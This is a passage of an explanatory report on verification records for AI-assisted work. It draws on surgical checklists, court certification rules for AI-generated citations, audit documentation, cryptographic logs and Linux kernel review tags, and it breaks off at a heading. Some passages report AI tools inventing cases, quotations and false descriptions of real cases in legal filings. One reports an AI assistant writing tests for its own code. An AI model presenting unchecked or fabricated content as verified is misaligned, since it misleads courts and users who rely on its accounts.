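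Urbach and colleagues argue that a study of more than 200,000 operations was large enough. Its 95% confidence interval, from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, rules out a halving of deaths but not a 10% reduction, which would still be valuable. The observed difference, if real, amounts to about 64 fewer deaths among the later patients.

Timing is another possible explanation, because the "after" period lasted only three months and began three months after each hospital introduced the list. In a debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019), Haynes and Gawande call this analysis very rapid and point out that it included many outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, from which patients rarely die. However, Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and hospitals that adopted the list early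 did no better than those that adopted it late.

Hospitals may also have used the checklist badly. They reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but patient notes elsewhere have recorded 100% compliance when observers saw far less. The title of an article in The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, expresses the same doubt. The article quotes Leape, a Harvard researcher whose editorial accompanied the study. The province did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had an educational programme or made some other special effort. Nobody knows how good these efforts were, so poor implementation is a plausible but unproven explanation.

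### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, tested the checklist in a stepped-wedge trial. In this design, every group eventually gets the treatment, in random order, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart.

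Complications followed 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before teams began using the checklist and 12.4% of the 3,083 operations after. Among the 2,263 operations in which teams used all three parts of the checklist, the rate was 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0% of patients, but that fall could be due to chance.

In the debate, Urbach and Dimick criticise the trial for leaving out operations in which teams did not follow the whole list. The 12.4% figure includes those operations, and the reduction is still large. But the criticism does apply to the adjusted analysis, which used only the operations with full compliance. Adjustment matters because orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. Because orthopaedics got the list first, it made up 33% of operations without the list and 55% of those with full compliance. Adjusting for specialty and other differences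 hardly changed the estimated benefit.

This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but operating room staff knew when they were using the list, and the study covered only five specialties in two hospitals. Only four of the 25 studies in a systematic review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, had a concurrent control group. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. None of the studies in developed countries found a significant fall in deaths, but 75% of those in developing countries did. Hospitals that routinely omit basic steps presumably have more to gain from a list.

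### Hospitals that would have improved anyway

Outcomes can improve for reasons unrelated to a checklist. Duclos, Peix and colleagues (2016), in *Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training*, studied 31 French hospitals that had already introduced a checklist. They randomly chose 16 to receive team training based on methods from aviation. The share of patients with major adverse events fell from 8.8% to 5.5% in the trained hospitals and from 7.9% to 5.4% in the other 15. The training had no clear effect when the two groups were compared, but a before-and-after study of the 16 trained hospitals alone would have made it appear to prevent more than a third of major adverse events.

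Selection can be just as misleading. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that made the list mandatory but fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients before the mandate, those whose teams completed the list had much lower odds of dying, and those whose teams skipped it had 57% higher odds. Skipping the list cannot explain that increase, because nobody had used it before the mandate either. Teams probably skipped it more often when patients were already in danger.

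South Carolina's results raise the same problem. All hospitals in the state could join a twelve-step programme. According to the Harvard Gazette, it had them adapt the checklist, test it on a small scale, then observe and coach teams. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports that deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the other 44. The 14 hospitals handled nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, so the overall death rate can have fallen only slightly, from about 3.45% to 3.36%.

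Both groups had similar trends before the programme, which makes the comparison more convincing. But finishing twelve voluntary steps takes capable managers, who may have improved other things too. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies may partly identify teams with the capacity to improve, but reply that motivated teams still need tools. That is fair, but a hospital that has to be forced to use the checklist should not expect the same result.

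### Scotland over fifteen years

*Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analysed 6.8 million Scottish hospital admissions that included an operation between 2000 and 2014. The death rate was almost flat until 2007. It fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals introduced the surgical checklist from 2008 to 2010, then by about 0.02 points a year. By 2014 it was 0.46%, compared with the 0.72% projected from the earlier trend.

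Deaths did not fall in the same way among patients who had no operation, so generally better hospital care is unlikely to explain the fall among surgical patients. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme that also aimed to reduce surgical infections and blood clots. The programme trained staff and displayed charts in operating suites showing how often each suite used the checklist. Ramsay and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish what caused the fall in deaths.

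The Scottish and Ontario results conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's surgical death rate fell by 0.06 percentage points between two periods whose midpoints were nine months apart. At the pace recorded during Scotland's rollout, it would have fallen by about 0.05 points in that time. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different mixes of operations and count deaths differently. Still, a gradual decline of this size would be hard to detect in a few months, whatever its cause.

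| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | 5 specialties, in random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, full compliance only, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |
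| *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* | 14 hospitals that completed a programme, against 44 others | 3.38% to 2.84%, against 3.50% to 3.71% | Not reported |
| Ramsay and colleagues | National trend over 15 years | 0.76% to 0.46% | Not reported |

### Is teamwork the active ingredient?

The surgical checklist requires people to introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong, so better teamwork could explain gains that the individual steps do not. In the debate, Haynes and Gawande say they designed the checklist to strengthen communication. They also report that the South Carolina hospitals with the largest improvements in teamwork had the largest reductions in deaths.

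*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies, partly supports this idea. Among studies that described how teams carried out the list, the benefits for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture were clearer than those for complications and deaths. But only 38% of the studies did so, and the rest don't show whether teams discussed the patient or recited the items.

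Other evidence is less favourable. In a parallel evaluation, Haugen and colleagues found no improvement in safety culture, although complications fell. The extra training in the French trial had no measurable benefit, but it may not have changed how teams worked. Teamwork could still matter, since a team can pause to check a patient's allergies without answering a questionnaire about culture any differently.

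### Michigan's success and England's attempt to repeat it

*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in Michigan intensive care units to prevent infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein. Its checklist had five steps: wash hands, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, prefer a vein under the collarbone, and remove lines the patient no longer needs. According to the summary *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

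England then tried to repeat this in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011, under the name Matching Michigan. Adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 days, almost the same as Michigan's rate. However, the units had joined in stages, and those still waiting improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate.

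For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff there. One of the 17 transformed its practice in response, five boosted efforts they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The recommended steps had been government policy since 2007, so many staff had nothing new to learn. Some also saw the programme as one more order from above and feared that officials would use their infection figures against them.

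Michigan's units met every six months and kept in touch through regular calls. Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe a theory that this created peer pressure and made infections seem like a shared problem that staff could solve. The programme also gave units data on their own infections, and its leaders relied mainly on persuasion, with an occasional threat of sanctions. England adopted the checklist but not most of the activity around it. Its units did not meet again after two training events, and few joined the online sessions.

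This is a good account of why the English programme added little, though it cannot prove which difference mattered. Units outside the programme were also adopting the five steps, so the English result does not mean the steps are useless. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a randomised trial elsewhere in the US in which hospitals using the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend.

The two programmes also measured infections differently. The Michigan programme asked infection specialists who were independent of the units for figures, while English units decided how to collect and report their own. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes a 60% fall in infections in adult units, but also substantial variation in how units detected and reported them. A unit that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections, even if its line care is no better.

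### What a record of AI checks could borrow

Checklists had the most potential to help where people often missed a step that was known to work, such as giving antibiotics on time. Looking up every reference in AI output is a similar step, and a verification record could prompt people to do it even late in a project.

The surgical checklist also makes a team stop while it can still act. A verification record can do this only if the consultant completes it before delivery. The team's conversation is harder to reproduce, because a person filling in a form alone has nobody to point out a missing step. A manager could ask the consultant to go through the most important entries on a short call. These analogies come from hospitals, where staff were checking their own actions, not text or code from an AI.

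Local support also matters, and a form cannot provide it. Someone has to cut items that do not fit the work, show people how to do the checks and give them time. The French trial suggests that a training course may not be enough.

A record made afterwards is useful for learning from errors. When the hospital finds that nearly 23% of patients missed their appointments, the manager can look up which check the report's 14% figure passed and add a count from the booking system to the checklist for the next report. Someone outside the consultant's team should count these errors, because a team that looks less carefully will also find fewer of its own mistakes.

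## Signed records in law and financial audit

Lawyers and auditors sign to confirm that they have done their checks, and those who sign falsely can lose money or their right to practise. A lawyer's certificate is usually only a sentence or two about the citations, but an audit file must be detailed enough for someone uninvolved in the audit to retrace the work. EU law takes a third approach for publishers, who don't have to label AI-generated text if a human has reviewed it.

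### From declaring AI use to certifying a check

Since December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada has required a signed declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. In a video described in Schmitz (2024), *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, one of the court's judges said litigants should ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Someone who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even if a person then confirms that every case exists. The declaration alerts the other side to the AI content but does not record whether anyone checked it. The judge hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

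In *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2025), a federal trial judge in Colorado, requires every filing to state whether its drafters used generative AI and to include the signatures of everyone who contributed. If they used it, each of them must certify that a human reviewed the AI's language for accuracy and that all citations refer to "actual non-fictitious cases or cited authority". The judge can strike a filing without this certification, but the party may refile it.

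Requiring lawyers to state whether they used AI makes a missing statement easier to interpret. In Canada, a missing declaration could mean that the lawyer used no AI, had never heard of the rule or was hiding something. In Wang's court, a lawyer who wants to hide AI use has to sign a false statement. The order's sample wording on checking is weaker, because a lawyer could write "All cited authority was manually reviewed by counsel of record" after reading every case or after only typing each case name into a search box.

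Several Florida circuit courts used to require filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, each in its own way. The Florida Supreme Court replaced these orders with one amendment to the rule on signatures, which took effect on 15 June 2026 and does not require filers to disclose AI use. Anyone who signs a court document now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as the Appellate Practice Section of The Florida Bar quotes it. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The wording has a practical advantage because nobody has to decide how much AI use counts. The signer is responsible for an invented case whether it came from a chatbot or a paralegal.

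Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Those who don't could lose their case. New York's October 2026 court guidance reportedly also calls for verification without disclosure.

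The most specific certification comes from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, whose new rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that filers will have to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ gives a fuller account, partly based on Reuters, in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026). It reports that filers must make sure that the authorities exist, the quotations and references are accurate, and the decisions support the arguments. The court can strike a document, disregard an argument, dismiss an appeal or make the offender pay the other side's costs.

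| Court | What the filer declares or certifies | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Court of Canada | The document contains AI-generated content | Anything, since the declaration covers no checks |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | Whether the drafters used AI and, if so, that a human reviewed its text and the citations are real | The reviewer may not have read the cited cases |
| Florida state courts | The authorities exist and the document cites them accurately | A real case may not support the point, depending on how judges interpret "accurately cited" |
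| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | A human verified the authorities and quotations | The checker may have misread a case or skipped the check |

The Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, once proposed a certificate stating that a human had reviewed "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*. The court dropped the idea in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The objection had some merit, because a lawyer's signature on a federal court filing already certifies that the legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A new certificate mostly repeats that duty, so much of its benefit has to come from reminding lawyers at the right moment. Reminders had almost no effect on peer reviewers, but they may work better on lawyers, who risk a fine.

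### Real cases with false descriptions

Judges have treated invented cases as the main problem. In the Tenth Circuit's *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), a litigant without a lawyer cited eleven cases that the judges could not find and two real ones that did not reasonably support her points. When they ordered her to explain, she blamed inconsistent citation formats and cited another invented case to show that courts tolerate such inconsistencies. The judges said the "principal misuse" was failing to verify that cases exist and the "lesser misuse" was failing to confirm that real cases support the argument.

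The judges upheld the decision against her and, as a sanction, dismissed the appeal in the alternative. In any future filing, she must state under penalty of perjury whether she used generative AI and verify that all case citations refer to "actual, existing cases". A brief that misdescribed a real case would still satisfy that order, but the court's 2027 rule, as РАПСИ describes it, would not allow such a brief.

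False descriptions of real cases are arguably more dangerous than invented cases, because a quick search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real one to find the error. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how such an error can survive a correction. The judge set out the facts in a letter to the lawyers (Will, 2026). The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. They blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and submitted a corrected brief.

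The correction removed quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the brief still relied on *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have financial stakes aligned with those of the organisations they serve. Will found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

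*Perconti* is a real case, so checking that it exists would not have caught the error. Comparing a quotation with the decision can expose invented words, but the corrected brief no longer had the quotation marks. Someone had to read the decision to see whether it supported the sentence. Yet the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote to the court that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". They also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with them first, and Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when citations are false.

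The judge then ordered the lawyer who had signed the brief to provide what amounts to a verification record. His affidavit had to give a timeline of how and when the lawyers used the AI tool, including who entered the prompts. It had to describe the cite-checking: what instructions the paralegal received, which databases they used, whether any attorney verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's edits reached the final version. He also had to explain why the flawed propositions stayed in and say whether he had personally reviewed the decisions before filing the correction. By July, he had to reconstruct under threat of sanctions details that would have taken a few minutes to write down in January.

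*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, reports the outcome. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had given the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500. The firm escaped joint responsibility because it had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. That may be a fair way to divide the blame, but the firm benefited from records of its policy and training even though neither had got this brief checked. Such records are much easier to produce than evidence that somebody read *Perconti*.

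Adding signatures does not necessarily add checks. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five attorneys were listed in the signature blocks of filings that contained defective AI-generated citations, which nobody had confirmed. The court found that all five had violated the rule on signatures but released one from further sanctions. Like nurses who share a double-check, each attorney may have assumed that someone else was checking carefully. Will cites the case for the principle that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to verify. They can give the work to a paralegal but remain responsible for it.

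An assurance given after the fact can be wrong too. In an earlier case before Will, a litigant without a lawyer admitted drafting a motion with AI but insisted that he had confirmed all the citations. The law firm Morris James (2025) reports that this was inaccurate, since the citations ranged from inventions to real cases that did not support his points. It would have been harder for him to produce a record of what he had looked up, and where, than to give the assurance.

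### Have certificates reduced false citations?

Nobody knows yet. The two figures that come closest to an answer measure something else.

In Canada, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared the use of AI, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. That is about one in 7,000, well below the lowest disclosure rate found in research journals. Crampton said people might not be using AI, might not know about the rule or might be deliberately ignoring it.

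The first explanation is probably incomplete. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints, the documents that open civil cases, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. In one county, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI help rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Canadian lawyers may have been slower to adopt AI, but even if they used it in only 1% of 28,000 filings, that would be 280 filings. A court cannot simply use a detector to find undeclared AI use, because on one sample in the study, changing a single threshold moved the share of complaints flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%.

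Declaring AI use also has a drawback for the person filing. The Canadian court promised not to draw negative conclusions from a declaration, but Crampton explained that other parties may then examine each citation much more carefully, which helps the court.

The Canadian figure counts declarations. It shows that the declaration rule failed to produce them, but it doesn't measure the quality of filings, because it would be the same whether the undeclared AI citations were all correct or all invented. A certificate that somebody checked the citations might work better or worse.

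The second figure comes from Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France who tracks court cases involving fabricated AI material. He had counted more than 1,500 cases worldwide by June 2026, including 54 in Florida, according to *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026). Henderson reports that such cases decreased in 2026, which Charlotin attributes to greater awareness of the problem and better language models.

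Certification rules may have contributed to that awareness, but the timing makes it hard to give them much credit. Florida's statewide rule took effect mid-year, and the Tenth Circuit's is not yet in effect. Both arrived while models were improving and newspapers were reporting on sanctioned lawyers. The worldwide count also combines courts with and without certificates.

The count also depends on what courts notice. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 false citations in one year and courts catch 60% of them, or 600. The next year, lawyers file 900, but more of them are false descriptions of real cases, and courts catch only half, or 450. The count falls by 25%, while the number of false citations falls by only 10%. A new rule could have the opposite effect if it makes judges look harder, raising the count in a year when filings improve.

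Florida could provide a much better test than counting sanctions. Its circuits adopted their own orders over several months before the statewide rule replaced them, so for a while some courts required certificates while others did not. Researchers could draw random filings from both groups and check whether each cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for. They would need filings from before and after each order, because the circuits that acted first may have had the worst problems. The period was short, and the study would need many filings to detect a change in a rare error.

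Courts also benefit from an opposing party with a reason to look for mistakes, which most users of AI-assisted work lack. The defendants in *Leiske* found the errors in five days. In another case, an airline's lawyers told the Tenth Circuit that they were "unable to locate several cases cited by Plaintiff", and the judges demanded an explanation (Colorado Politics, 2026). A high chance of detection makes even a modest penalty worth avoiding. The hospital manager who receives a report on missed appointments has no opposing party to check it, so the same one-line certificate would deserve less trust on that report.

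Penalties can also tempt people to hide the cause of an error. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who filed fabricated quotations and then told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake, without disclosing that an AI tool had produced the errors. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

### What auditors have to write down

Audit working papers contain most of what court certificates omit. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, and the PCAOB's AS 1215 both require that an experienced outsider be able to follow the work. ISA 230 also requires a record of the extent of the review, so a partner who read only the summary should not appear to have reviewed everything.

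The most useful requirement for a verification record is that auditors identify the specific items they tested. For purchase orders, they might list the dates and order numbers. If they tested every fiftieth invoice, they would record the source of the invoice list, the first invoice tested and the interval. An outsider can then find the same invoices and repeat the test.

A lawyer could do the same for citations. A hypothetical entry for the Delaware brief might be "*Perconti*: read the full decision on 21 January; it concerns personal use of corporate funds; it does not discuss aligned financial interests". Anyone who wrote that would have seen that the sentence in the brief had to be removed. Such an entry would take longer than signing a certificate only because somebody would have to read the decision first.

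Auditors must also finish assembling the audit file by a deadline. Under the PCAOB's AS 1215, they now have 14 days after releasing the audit report, down from 45. Under ISA 230, the usual limit is 60 days. After the PCAOB's deadline, auditors cannot delete anything from the file, and any addition must show who made it, when and why. These restrictions matter because people are tempted to improve a record once they know someone will read it. In 2016, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a case involving false audit reports and working papers altered to mislead inspectors.

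Software that adds dates automatically makes backdating harder but not impossible. The PCAOB fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 in 2021 because staff had backdated their sign-offs on working papers. The audit software took the date from the computer, so staff changed the computer's clock. The sign-offs were genuine and may have followed real reviews, but the file no longer showed whether those reviews took place before the firm signed its opinion.

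PCAOB inspectors found at least one failure to obtain enough evidence for the auditor's opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, compared with 46% in 2023. The PCAOB chooses many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Such a failure does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Some of the auditors may have done more work than they recorded, but unrecorded work counts for little under the standard, which gives auditors a good reason to document their work as they do it. The inspection results suggest that trained professionals still leave many gaps in their work despite detailed rules, signatures and the threat of fines.

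The UK's Financial Reporting Council issued guidance on documenting AI in audits in June 2025, built around an example of an AI tool that picks out unusual accounting entries. The guidance covers documenting both the tool and its use on a particular audit. Both are necessary because a firm can test a tool once and keep the results centrally, but those results will not show whether this year's team gave it complete data or followed up the entries it flagged. The council also reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

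### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Human review can remove the duty to disclose AI use under the EU's AI Act, but not in Canada's Federal Court. Article 50 of the Act requires organisations to disclose that they used AI to generate or alter text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

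The exemption gives publishers a reason to review AI-generated text, but also to count a quick glance as a review. The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be or what the reviewer has to check. The European Commission has arranged for experts to draft a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content, which gives some guidance. Under the first draft, from December 2025, publishers relying on the exemption would keep a short record that identifies who held editorial responsibility, outlines the staff and procedures for review, gives the date of approval and points to the approved version.

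Tying the approval to one version is a good idea because it exposes any later rewriting by the AI. The other details establish who is responsible, but not what anyone checked or found. If the hospital published the consultant's report on its website, an editor could read that patients missed 14% of appointments, approve it because it sounded about right, and still fill in every item of that record truthfully.

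## Records written by software and by AI agents

Software can fill in part of a verification record without depending on anyone's memory or honesty. While the consultant works on the hospital report, it can save each version of the file, the time of every edit, the sources somebody opened, and every command an AI agent ran, with its output. These entries cover only actions. A log can show that someone had the booking system open for six minutes on Tuesday, but not whether they counted the missed appointments or were looking at another screen.

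### Tying a check to one version

A tick often stays in place after the text it refers to has changed. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, can reveal the change. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

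For the hospital report, this would work as follows:

1. A colleague recounts the missed appointments, and the software saves the hash of the current draft in the record.
2. The consultant delivers the report and the record.
3. The manager's software calculates the hash of the delivered file and compares it with the one in the record.

If the hashes match, the colleague had exactly this version of the report. If they differ, someone has changed the file since, though the change may be as small as a moved comma.

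Changing one comma would therefore put all 200 entries in doubt. A separate hash for each claim avoids this but can miss a change elsewhere that affects the claim, such as a new definition of "missed" in an appendix. The entry should also include hashes of the definition and the data.

### Signatures and append-only logs

A hash does not show who made an entry, so someone who alters the report could also calculate a new hash and put it in the record. Digital signatures make this harder. The colleague's software holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and uses it to calculate a signature from the entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the entry. If someone changes the count from 11,300 to 7,000, the check fails, and only a person with the private key can make a new signature that passes.

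But the colleague has that key and could later replace the entry. An append-only log exposes such replacements because each new hash depends on the one before it. In a toy version, each hash is calculated by adding the number in the new entry to the previous hash, multiplying by 7 and keeping the last three digits. Suppose the colleague finds three errors, records 3, and later changes that entry to 0.

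| Entry | Original log | Log after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims sampled: 60 | (0 + 60) × 7 = 420, hash 420 | The same, hash 420 |
| Errors found: 3, later changed to 0 | (420 + 3) × 7 = 2,961, hash 961 | (420 + 0) × 7 = 2,940, hash 940 |
| Missed appointments: 11,300 | (961 + 11,300) × 7 = 85,827, hash 827 | (940 + 11,300) × 7 = 85,680, hash 680 |

If the colleague emailed the last hash, 827, to the manager on the day of the check, the manager can see that the log has changed. In the toy version, anyone could find other entries that also give 827, so real logs use a method such as SHA-256.

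The email is essential because someone who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate every hash after it, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent hash. An outside server can also supply the time, which stops people from backdating entries by changing a computer's clock, as Deloitte's Canadian staff did.

None of these methods checks whether an entry is true when someone makes it. If the colleague signs "recounted from the booking system" without having opened that system, the log will keep the false entry unchanged.

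### PROV and build attestations

PROV, the web's standard model for provenance, describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. The documentation for prov, a Python library, defines an entity as a thing, such as a file or a dataset, and an activity as something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities or uses them. It defines an agent as a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

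Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, use the example of a newspaper article about crime. In the machine-readable version hosted by CellML, a project for sharing biological models, a man named Derek combines a dataset with a list of regions and makes a chart from the result. The recount of missed appointments would look like this in the same terms:

| From | Relation | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
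| Recount (activity) | used | Report, version 3 (entity) |
| Recount (activity) | used | Booking system export (entity) |
| Recount (activity) | wasAssociatedWith | The colleague (agent) |
| Result: 11,300 of 50,000 (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Recount (activity) |
| Report, version 4 (entity) | wasDerivedFrom | Result: 11,300 of 50,000 (entity) |

A reader could trace the corrected rate in version 4 back to the booking system and the person who did the count. But PROV has no standard relation for "confirmed" or "contradicted", so the record does not show that version 3 was wrong. The line connecting the recount to version 3 would be the same if the colleague had only corrected a spelling mistake. An organisation using PROV for verification would have to add its own terms for verdicts.

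Software security has a format much closer to a verification record. An in-toto statement is a standard way to attach a claim to a file, identified by name and hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software from tampering while developers build and distribute it, uses these statements for verification summaries. A summary records the verifier, the time, the policy applied, the evidence used and the result, either PASSED or FAILED. It can also include hashes of the policy and the evidence, which would reveal whether someone had later substituted an easier policy.

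The value of a PASSED result depends on the policy. If the hospital required someone outside the project to recount every figure that affects staffing, a pass would be strong evidence that the 14% had been properly checked. A policy that required only a valid signature would have passed the figure without that check. SLSA's own levels mostly concern how securely developers built a program, so a program can meet them and still give wrong answers.

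C2PA's signed Content Credentials are weaker on this point, because they don't require anyone to have checked the content.

### Review tags in the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have recorded reviews and tests in a simple text format for almost two decades. Each proposed change, or patch, comes with a message, and people add tagged lines to it. Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines the tags:

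| Tag | What it means | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed-off-by | The person helped write or pass on the patch and certifies the right to submit it | Whether anyone tested it |
| Acked-by | The person has at least looked at the patch and accepts it | Which parts they looked at |
| Tested-by | The named person tested the patch successfully in some environment | Which tests, and where |
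| Reviewed-by | The person did a technical review, reported any concerns and knows of no serious remaining problem | Whether the patch works, which the reviewer does not guarantee |

Reviewed-by has the most useful definition because it covers both what the reviewer did and what they do not promise. The tags also credit testers and reviewers, which is a reason to add them.

Developers noticed the weakness of Tested-by early on. In a 2007 email discussion, Fitzhardinge took it to mean "I did something that exercised the patch, and it didn't explode". In messages quoted by Preece (2007), Stefan Richter argued that the tag was useful only for simple tests or when the tester was known to be rigorous. J. Bruce Fields replied that people could describe the test in the body of the message. That is still good advice, because "Tested-by" with no description, like "reviewed and edited as needed", doesn't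 record what was checked.

Under another kernel rule, if a patch changes substantially, its author should remove the Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags and usually mention having done so. The author has to judge what counts as substantial. Comparing hashes would detect every change but would not show whether the change was important. It would make sense to use both, with software flagging changes and a person deciding whether the earlier check still applies.

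A set of patches from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, shows why the type of test matters. According to reports quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), the AI assistant Claude Code wrote the code and its tests and reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks himself and saw a 23-fold speed-up on an artificial workload. Other reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. Speed benchmarks aren't designed to find such faults. Anyone relying on the word "tested" would need to know that Torvalds had measured speed and that the AI had written the other tests for its own code.

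### The kernel's tag for AI assistance

The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* originally asked developers to add an Assisted-by tag naming the AI tool and its version. It also forbade AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags, because only a human can make the legal certification in that tag. The human submitter was responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code.

Developers soon disagreed about the tag. In a July 2026 discussion quoted by Stoakes (2026), Jeff Layton proposed dropping it because many people did not use it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep it because he reviewed AI-assisted patches differently. Later that month, Corbet (2026) posted a patch that would have replaced the tool's name with "LLM", partly to avoid free advertising. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was deleting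 the tags. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding how the developer had used the model, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

By October, about 10% of 18,533 changes in the upcoming version had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more common. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Slashdot reports that the maintainers decided at a meeting on 8 October to drop the requirement, and the kernel's current guidance does not include it.

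LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that nobody will be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. Investigators could not have relied on the tag anyway because so many people left it out, which weakens this objection. The post also quotes a report that maintainers still want developers to explain how they made a patch, but in the introductory email instead of the permanent history. Reviewers get that email when they need it, but someone investigating a defect years later would have to search the mailing-list archive.

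The Linux kernel documentation now concentrates on checking. An AI agent that finds a significant bug must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. It must then write, build and test a fix, and state explicitly if it could not do any of these steps. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. These requirements are much more useful than a declaration of AI use because a maintainer can run the reproducer without trusting the agent, and the agent has clear permission to report that it did not test something.

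### Formats for AI-written code

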